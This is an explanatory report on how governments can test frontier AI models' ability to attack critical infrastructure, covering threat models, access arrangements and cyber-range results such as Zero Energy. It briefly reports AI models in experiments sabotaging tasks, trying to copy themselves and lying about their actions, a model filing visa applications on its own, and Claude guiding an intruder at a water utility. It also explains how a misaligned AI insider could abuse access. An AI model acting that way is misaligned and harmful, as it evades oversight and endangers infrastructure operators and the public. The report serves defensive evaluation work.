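Models have still needed human help to attack physical equipment. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to help adapt an existing attack from one industrial controller to another. According to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), they had to give the model significant guidance and accidentally destroyed some of the hardware. Water utilities use controllers of this kind, according to Jones's *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (2026). The accident suggests that an agent acting alone could also damage equipment unintentionally.

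Attackers have begun to use this kind of help. In January 2026, an unidentified intruder used AI tools extensively inside a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and Claude guided the intruder toward industrial equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos, the security company that investigated the intrusion, also found that attackers in 2025 were mapping how critical plants control their physical processes, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Attackers need this information to work out which changes would stop a service.

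On this evidence, an assessor in late 2026 could conclude that a model can complete the first two stages alone, at least against weak defences. The best models can also do much of the third stage, working out which changes would stop the service, if they have good information about the plant. The fourth stage is making those changes on real equipment, and the evidence suggests that models can help a person do this, but not that they can do it alone. None of these tests measured whether a model could keep a service down while engineers worked to restore it, so the assessor should mark the last stage as unknown.

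### A model that is already inside

A government may give a model access to its systems, which removes the first stage of the path and perhaps the second. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) compare such a model to an employee with a security clearance in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. American policy defines insider risk as the danger that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Because the definition covers unwitting harm, an assessor can apply it to a model without deciding whether the model has intentions.

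AI models already have considerable access to government systems. The US Department of War runs them on classified networks, and its internal service, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Staff can use the service to build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The NSA reportedly uses limited-release models to search for exploitable weaknesses. A model used this way could have both access to a network and information about where that network's defences are weak.

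Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied others control over parts of it. A model with the same permissions could do this without having to get past any outer defence.

In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and lied about their actions. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such behaviour in tests designed to provoke it does not show what a model will do in deployment. Separate tests are needed to measure how often models take unsanctioned actions. Most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, limit the harm it could do if it evades testing and monitoring, and define in advance which behaviour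 would end its access. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and so has an interest in the recommendation to test models.

The risks from models and from people differ in at least two ways, so calling them "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. An agency can test a model in thousands of situations before giving it access, which it can't do with an employee. But one employee's bad judgement usually affects one job, while copies of the same model may make the same mistake in every office that uses it. A clearance system for models should therefore give particular weight to how many critical systems rely on a single model.

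### A worked example with invented numbers

A threat model can also produce an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of completing each of the five stages once it has completed the one before. This figure and the others in the example are invented. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is the product of the five:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%

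If the attacker makes ten independent attempts, the attack as a whole fails only if all ten fail:

1 − (1 − 0.33)^10 ≈ 0.98, or 98%

Attempts are independent if the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next, as with rolls of a die. Ten attempts on the same power station are rarely independent. If the station has one defence that stops this model every time, the chance of success at that stage is zero. The product is then also zero, and repeated attempts do not raise it.

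The assessor often does not know whether a station has such a defence. Suppose that one station in five has it, and that the model always gets past this stage at the other four. The average chance that one attempt succeeds is still 33%, because the model passes this stage at 80% of stations. But the chance that at least one of ten attempts on the same station succeeds is now only about 80%, because every attempt fails if that station has the defence.

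| Invented assumption | One attempt | Ten attempts on the same station |
|---|---|---|
| Five stages at 80% each, attempts independent | 33% | 98% |
| The model starts inside, with three stages left | 51% | More than 99% |
| One station in five has a defence that always works | 33% | 80% |
| The operator notices the first failure and shuts the attacker out | 33% | 33% |
| The station has a defence that blocks every attempt | 0% | 0% |

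An attacker who would accept any station as a target can try ten different ones once each. The chance of at least one success then returns to 98%, even if one station in five is immune. The assessor should therefore state whether the concern is losing one particular site or losing any site of that kind.

It is hard to show that a defence will block every attempt. The AI security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the same model, with its safeguards off, broke into Zero Energy, an enterprise range with no deliberately planted way in. The two testers used different targets, so their results need not conflict. An assessor who enters a zero for one stage needs evidence about that defence, and should check it again for each new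 model.

### The dispute over numerical estimates

The most detailed published attempt to do this with real data comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its partners. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. In two of them, skilled attackers cross from the office network of an infrastructure operator to its industrial controls and sabotage them, once at a small facility and once at a large one. For each kind of attack, the authors calculated:

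expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They broke the chance of success into stages and multiplied the probabilities of each stage, as in the invented example. They first used past incidents and expert review to estimate the risk without AI. Then they estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could complete certain tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which have 40 tasks each.

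AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate rose significantly again for a model that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. Models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so the estimate for the more capable model is probably now more relevant.

However, the inputs were largely informed guesses. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine took part, and they estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For the others, including both infrastructure scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both the human experts and Claude estimated, their probabilities were close, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts'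 figures implied a much larger rise in total risk than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same bias affects the infrastructure scenarios, their estimates are too low.

Murray and colleagues reply that publishing uncertain numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Their own work, for example, leaves out attacks on infrastructure by amateur hackers, because amateurs generally can't carry them out. Someone who thinks recent models have changed this can add such a scenario and see how much the total rises. Nobody could check the judgement this way if an assessor had only written that the risk was "moderate".

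The Frontier Model Forum considers thresholds based on estimated risk hard to apply reliably, because future risks are so uncertain. The five-stage example supports this objection. It assumes an 80% chance of success at each stage, but nobody has enough data on AI attacks against power grids to tell whether the true chance is 70% or 90%. A single attempt would succeed 17% of the time at 70% per stage and 59% of the time at 90%.

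Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and a government should follow that advice. It can still use such a model to find which assumption affects the answer most. If the result depends mainly on how quickly staff can restore power by hand, for instance, the government would learn more from a recovery exercise at the plant than from another test of the AI model.

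## Getting access to the model in time

A developer normally keeps a closed model's parameters on computers that it owns or rents, so a government that wants to test the model usually has to ask the developer for access. The developer may agree voluntarily, or a contract or law may require it to. Otherwise, the government has only the same access as the public.

| Route | Earliest possible access | Can the developer refuse? | What testers get |
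|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | During training, if the developer is willing | Yes | Often a version with weaker safeguards or none |
| Government contract | Before an agency starts using the model | Yes, by giving up the contract | Whatever the contract specifies |
| Statute | Whenever the law specifies | Not lawfully | Whatever the law specifies |
| Customer account | On release | Yes, by closing the account | The public version, with safeguards on |
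| Download | When the developer publishes the parameters | No | The parameters themselves |

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. It announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

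The agreements provide for tests before and after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. NIST did not break this figure down by developer or subject, so it is little help in judging how thoroughly CAISI examined any one model. Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which implies that they sometimes don't. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. This should help with critical functions, because most people who know how a power grid fails work outside CAISI.

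A company can also decline to sign an agreement. Meta had not yet signed one when the White House pressed it to submit its models in June, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

### Contracts and statutes

Governments buy a lot of AI and can make testing a condition of sale. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models deployed to federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Such a rule would cover only models that developers want to sell to the government. A company could sell an older model and keep its most capable one for its own staff, without the Pentagon testing it.

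The prospect of a contract can also pressure companies to accept a formally voluntary review. TechTarget questioned whether the review under Executive Order 14409 would really be optional for companies that work with federal agencies or are bidding to do so.

A statute can require access to models whose developers do not want an agreement or a contract. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model in certain cases, such as when investigating a systemic risk, and request access to the model to do so. American agencies have no equivalent general power, and Executive Order 14409 does not give them one. Congress could require testing, and according to the Congressional Research Service, one bill, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation before deployment for certain models. Even with such a law, testers would want the developer's cooperation, because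 its engineers know best how to get good results from the model.

### The access terms of Executive Order 14409

Section 3(b) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, outlines a voluntary framework. Developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These conditions matter to developers because an official who copied the model's parameters could give a rival the product of the training run.

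Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer less and still follow the order. A draft from May had a 90-day review period, according to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review may be too short to identify the risks. A short period is a particular problem for tests of critical functions, since testers may need to build a realistic copy of a control network first. They can avoid some of the delay by building it before the model arrives.

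Trusted partners are organisations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that get a model before the public does. They can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. Under section 3(b), the developer and the government choose these partners together, but in practice the government may make the final decision. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now require government approval. The White House says that participation is voluntary.

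Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the White House would not say what the framework contains or when companies would start using it. The order makes the benchmarks classified but does not say that the framework is. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA gets a model without safeguards, or for how many of the 30 days it has access.

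### What each level of access allows an assessor to conclude

An agency that says it tested a model before release may have had only the access a customer gets, or nearly everything the developer has. An assessor therefore has to negotiate four points before testing, and report the outcome of that negotiation alongside the test results.

**Final model or earlier snapshot.** A snapshot is a copy of the parameters that the developer saves partway through training. If a snapshot can break into a simulated power company, the final model very probably can too. If the snapshot fails, that is much weaker evidence that the final model will fail, because the model may gain the missing skill later in training. For example, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the AISI industrial range that an earlier version had failed.

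An assessor can draw conclusions about what customers will receive only by testing the final version. The assessor should ask the developer to confirm in writing that the released model is the one the government tested. If testers hold the parameters, they can compute a hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, and compare it with the hash of the released version.

Testers need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what the model could do for a thief, a hostile state or an insider at the developer, while tests with them show what an ordinary customer could get from it and how well the safeguards hold. An assessor who has only the public version can't tell whether the model is unable to attack or is able but refuses. Switching off the developer's external filters isn't enough, because the model may still refuse as a result of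 its training. To measure capability accurately, testers also need a version without refusal training.

**Access to the written reasoning.** Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they act, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can help testers work out why an attack failed. A model that misread an error message may succeed on the next attempt, but one that never understood the control system probably won't. The text may also show that an agent misunderstood its task, as happened in some of AISI's runs in July. Without the full text, assessors can still report what the model did, but they should be more cautious about explaining it. Even with the text, any explanation is provisional because the written reasoning may be incomplete.

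Testing a model on the developer's computers is quicker to arrange than testing it on classified ones, and the developer's engineers can fix problems. However, the developer may be able to see the test, so the government can't safely include secret details of how a defence network is built or which of its weaknesses remain unfixed. Without those details, the assessor can draw conclusions about typical networks but not about that one.

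Classified computers make the more specific test possible, and NIST says that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments. But the government then has to run and protect a very valuable model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that holding sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. The developer's machines are good enough for most tests, and a government could keep the classified ones for the few tests that depend on secrets.

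If an assessor can get agreement on only one of these points, it should usually be access to a version without safeguards. Testers who can't see the model's reasoning can partly make up for that by running more attempts, but more attempts won't reveal the full ability of a model that keeps refusing.

### Why a test before release may already be late

Developers use new models internally before they sell them. Staff may have a model write code, run experiments or look for security flaws, often with more permissions and fewer safeguards than a customer would get. The 30 days in section 3(b) count back from the release to trusted partners, so they give no protection during internal use.

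Suppose that a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and gives it to its own engineers that day. It plans to release the model to trusted partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 July. If the government gets the full 30 days before the partner release, its access begins on 2 May, after the engineers have used the model for two months. The government's test can influence both releases, but not how the company first used the model.

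In those months, somebody may steal the model. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, has said that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from doing so, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The model may also do harm by acting on outside systems by itself. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications with the State Department during testing.

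The administration has responded with measures that apply before release but do not give it access to the model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October a White House task force said that companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, which they can do only after an incident has happened. Aydogan noted that the task force's statement named no penalties.

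Testing during training would give an earlier warning. If testers examined a snapshot of the model every few weeks, they could see how fast an ability was growing, and the developer could tighten its security before the model became dangerous. Section 3(b) makes this possible because it lets developers approach the government about models still under development.

Developers have reasons to resist frequent testing during development. It takes up engineers' time and exposes more of the company's methods, and an unfinished model may do badly for reasons that disappear a week later. Governments also have few skilled testers, who could spend months on snapshots that nobody will use. Testing at release avoids that waste and covers the version customers will get.

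The best arrangement is probably to run short automated tests on snapshots and save the full assessment until the developer first wants to give the model broad internal access. The government would then need only a brief check for changes before release. This moves the main test earlier without requiring many more testers. However, it depends on the developer disclosing when internal use begins, and section 3(b) contains no provision for that.

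### The dispute over who tests first

AISI depends on mostly American companies for access to models, and it temporarily lost some of that access in September 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An unnamed American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

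Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and offered it only to a group of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was one of two times within a month that Anthropic did not submit a model. The reported request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. AISI could presumably still use a publicly released model as a customer, but it would have lost early access and access to any version without safeguards.

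On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters, whose account of the story ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), got no immediate response from the companies or Trump's representatives. Butcher, also relaying the Telegraph, wrote that the decision covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The evidence for the reversal is thinner than for the original request, since it comes from one newspaper. But AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so OpenAI at least is giving it more access than a customer gets.

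The American position has some merit. A model that finds flaws in widely used software endangers everyone who runs that software, and each extra tester is another place from which the model could leak or act on outside systems. AISI's own tests in July allowed agents to reach real organisations. But British systems use much of the same software, and a second team may find attacks the first missed. If American agencies use the full 30 days and the developer releases the model straight afterwards, Britain gets no time to test it. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, and CAISI and AISI have already worked together on a Chinese model.

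### Foreign and open-weight models

The American review will reportedly apply only to closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) attributes this to Axios, and giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarises a separate account from people familiar with a White House meeting. Executive Order 14409 does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the administration could include open models without changing the order.

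The government has good reason to seek early access to American developers' open models, since nobody can recall them after release. Exempting Chinese developers makes more sense, because they would be unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. CAISI's agreements are separate from the order, so the agency could still seek early access from an American company that plans to publish its model's parameters.

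Once the parameters are public, a government can download them and test the model without anyone's permission. Testers can run it on classified machines, read all of its written reasoning and train away its refusals. They can also train it on attacks to see how much better it gets at them, and repeat the tests whenever their methods improve. This is better access than most developers grant to a closed model, but attackers get it on the same day. Operators can still use the test results to decide which weaknesses to repair first.

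A closed foreign model is harder to examine. The government may have to open an account like any other customer and test the model with its safeguards on, while the developer can watch and cut off access. Such a test can show that the public version is dangerous, but if it finds no danger, it reveals little about the version that the developer's own government might be using.

Tests of American closed models can partly fill this gap. The leading Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, so a government that tests a new American model also gets a rough forecast of what anyone may soon be able to download. It can use those months to prepare the operators of critical functions, even if it never gets early access to the Chinese models.

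## Measuring what a model can do without human help

Testers give the model an attack to carry out and let it work alone, because hints from an expert would make it unclear how much of the success came from the model. The tests range from puzzles that a professional can solve in minutes to simulated company networks that take a model days. AISI has moved steadily towards harder tests since 2023, when it mostly tested models through chat. Simple tests are cheap to run and give exact scores, but they leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult.

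### Single puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the designers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website. A model that finds the weakness can read the flag and submit it, and a computer marks the answer right or wrong. A puzzle might require the model to take a program apart to see how it works (reverse engineering) or to trick a website into showing a private file. The score is the share of puzzles the model solves. AISI sorts its own tasks into four levels of difficulty.

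In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner hacking tasks. No model had solved AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. AISI then tested GPT-5.5, which solved 71.4% of the hardest separate tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That gap is too small to show that GPT-5.5 was better at hacking. Even on a set of 100 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a gap of three percentage points, and Mythos Preview's two scores differ by more than that.

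A high score on these puzzles does not show that a model can attack an organisation. Each puzzle is known to contain a weakness, whereas a real attacker may spend days searching a system that has none. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticises the puzzles for their limited complexity and for leaving out the monitoring that defenders use.

Puzzles also don't test whether a model can complete a long series of dependent steps, as an attack on a power company would require. A model that solves 95% of puzzles would get through 32 in a row only about 19% of the time, if it had one try at each. Puzzles are most useful for ruling out models as threats. If testers have worked hard to get a model to perform at its best and it still fails the beginner level, it is very unlikely to be able to bring down a payment system by itself.

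### Flaws in real software

Puzzle designers invent the flaws in their puzzles. A more realistic test uses software that people actually run. It can measure how well a model exploits a flaw that somebody has already described or how well it finds a new one.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 20 known, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. The model succeeds if it makes a real copy of Chrome run code of the model's choosing. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to the security vendor MindFort. The same model scored 39.0% on a newer version of the test, which uses flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

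The model may have learned about the older flaws from explanations in its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, 39.0% is the better guide to how it would handle a flaw that became public last week. The 100% figure still matters to a power company that installs updates months late, because the older flaws remain on its computers.

Irregular's FrontierCyber test puts the model closer to an attacker's position. The model gets current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal that testers can verify. Irregular does not plant a flaw or define a route to the goal, so the model may have to discover a zero-day or work out how to use a known flaw in a realistic configuration. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July.

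| Irregular's predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the tiers by how hard it expected each challenge to be, and the models' results only partly match that ranking. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three lower tiers. An assessor therefore can't assume a model that fails an easier-looking target will also fail a harder-looking one.

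The failure on the Elite tier is the best evidence in these results that GPT-6 Astra had a limit. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of Elite challenges, which Irregular does not report. Failing all of fifty challenges would be much stronger evidence than failing all of five.

Some of the successes also need qualification. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that runs commands on the server. Anyone who could reach such a server over a network could use it to read the server's data. The model also found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which confines code from web pages. An attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox in an ordinary copy of the browser.

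A high score on this kind of test shows that a model can produce one component of an attack. The attacker still has to find an organisation that runs the vulnerable software, reach the machine running it and get from there to something that matters.

### The length of task a model can finish

A success rate depends on which tasks the testers chose, so it says little about how fast models are improving. AISI therefore also estimates each model's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI calculates it as follows:

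1. Find out how long a cyber expert would take on each task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
2. Run each model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. Work out how the model's success rate changes as the tasks get longer.
4. Find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This is its 80% time horizon.
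5. Repeat this for the most capable models at each date, and fit an exponential curve to the results. The curve gives the doubling time, the number of months in which the horizon doubles.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. This means that it succeeded about four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, and the model itself may have taken more or less time. The doubling time shows how quickly such a figure grows:

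later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months passed ÷ doubling time)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

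Other researchers have found similar rates. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024. Lyptus measured the length of task that models complete half the time, so its horizons are longer than AISI's would be for the same models. The agreement on the rate is still reassuring because the three groups tested different tasks or skills.

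AISI's estimate doesn't depend on any single model. When its researchers left out one model at a time, the estimated doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The method is weaker on long tasks because AISI had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and it had timed few people on them.

By May, those six tasks could no longer measure the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and AISI had no harder tasks to show where the models would become less reliable. In such a case, an assessor should report that the horizon is longer than the test can measure rather than give a precise number.

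A time horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test, so a model with a long horizon can't necessarily do every job an expert could finish in that time. AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly. AISI's tasks are self-contained and don't require a model to deal with a security team.

The 80% standard is also too strict for some attacks and too lenient for others. An attacker who can easily retry would accept a model that succeeds one time in ten, and at that rate the model could do longer tasks than its 80% horizon suggests. An attacker who has one chance to get past an alarm needs a success rate much higher than 80%.

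### The Last Ones

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine its skills over a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company's network, where a model has to complete a 32-step attack that takes human professionals about 20 hours. AISI records whether the model reaches the end, which shows whether it can carry out the attack alone. It also records how many steps the model completes, which helps to compare models that all fail.

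AISI published its first comparison in March 2026, in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and on a smaller industrial range, Cooling Tower. The models got further when AISI gave them more computing power, but none finished The Last Ones.

A month later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. Blockport gives Mythos Preview's average as 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. An assessor who looked only at the average would have missed the more important change, which is that Mythos Preview could sometimes complete every step.

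AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 and was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges.

These results show that a model can attack a small, weakly defended company once it has access to the network. AISI drew the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. The designers left a route through the test network for the model to find, so a complete run does not show that the model could get through a network whose owners had tried to close every route.

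### Zero Energy

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to test that. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and despite its name, the models' task involved no energy equipment. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review its defences (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

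The company's network has separate parts for corporate staff, administrators and researchers. Each part has its own Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts and permissions on Windows computers. The company encrypts or signs its internal traffic, runs automated protection on its machines, and has a dedicated computer for its most powerful administrator accounts. AISI did not build in a route through these defences, so the testers did not know in advance whether one existed.

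Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but it had no passwords for the network. It had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the password hash of their main administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores, and an attacker can often log in with it without knowing the password. AISI told the models the goal but not how to achieve it.

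| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in the testing equipment, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even so, the change from no successes to success in every completed run within two generations of OpenAI's models is far too large to be due to luck, though it doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra would never fail.

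Besides trying well-known attacks, the models formed ideas about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. For a government, this means a defence may be unsafe even if nobody has published a way round it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Its fastest, which headlines used, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median better describes a typical run, but the fastest still matters for planning a defence because an attacker could start a dozen copies of the model at once and get in as soon as one succeeded. The whole attack would probably cost about $2,000 or less.

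To compare the model with people, AISI would have to give professional attackers the same range and goal. Some press coverage instead compared the five hours with the five months AISI needed to design, build and secure the range, which, as Thesis9 pointed out, compares passing a test with building it.

#### What Zero Energy leaves out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would find the models harder to misuse than these results suggest. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, which tried to trick the models into complying, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

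An error in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They were supposed to start outside the network and first break into the machines exposed to the outside world, but the error let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and contact protected systems directly. Zero Energy therefore shows little about whether these models can get into a company from outside. It shows more about what they could do once an attacker had a foothold, such as after an employee opened a malicious attachment. Real attackers often start from such a position, so the result is still useful, though narrower than intended.

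During the test, automated protection could block some actions, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and disconnect a machine. In a company with good monitoring, 15 hours would give defenders many chances to notice an intruder, especially one running experiments on their systems, but the test can't show how often they would notice one and stop it.

AISI turned off several Windows protections because they did not work well inside a simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates login secrets from the rest of the computer. Attackers often steal these secrets to move through Windows networks. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models may have benefited from both gaps, and repeating the test with the protections on would show how much.

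Other simplifications could have made the task harder. The range was small and had no cloud services or old, forgotten machines, so it offered fewer ways in than most real companies do. It had no real users for a model to deceive, and the models had no internet access. AISI also did not try every way to improve the models' performance, and it described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The test ended once the model had recovered the password hash, so the model did not have to keep its access, cross into a network that controls equipment, or damage anything. For a critical function, those untested steps are the largest gap. In the five-stage threat model for a power company, Zero Energy covers part of the first stage, getting into the office network. An assessor can now say that the best models can take over a well-configured office network by themselves if they start with a foothold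 and nobody is monitoring it. Before December, the published range results supported that claim only for weakly defended networks.

AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. On the same day, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described AI progress as changing the risk for every organisation.

### Comparing Zero Energy with Irregular's results

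GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run but fewer than half of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, and none in the top tier. The type of target may explain much of the difference. Each FrontierCyber challenge has a fixed target, and the model fails if it can't find a flaw in it. In a company network like Zero Energy's, the attacker can choose the weakest of many machines, accounts and settings, or combine several small mistakes. If this explanation is right, a model may be able to take over an organisation even though it can't break the organisation's best-protected product.

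Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, its own test resembling a cyber range, which has ten long scenarios in which a model has to plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. So two independent testers found that Astra was much better than Sol at long attacks.

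Irregular's results on evasion are more reassuring. Its Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. Zero Energy did not test evasion, because no one was trying to catch the models, so a defended network might have stopped GPT-6 Astra more often than AISI's results suggest. Irregular didn't report on GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster and cheaper model. A short evasion exercise is also very different from hiding from a security team for 15 hours. A government that runs critical functions should next measure whether a model can do that.

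### Replacing tests that models have outgrown

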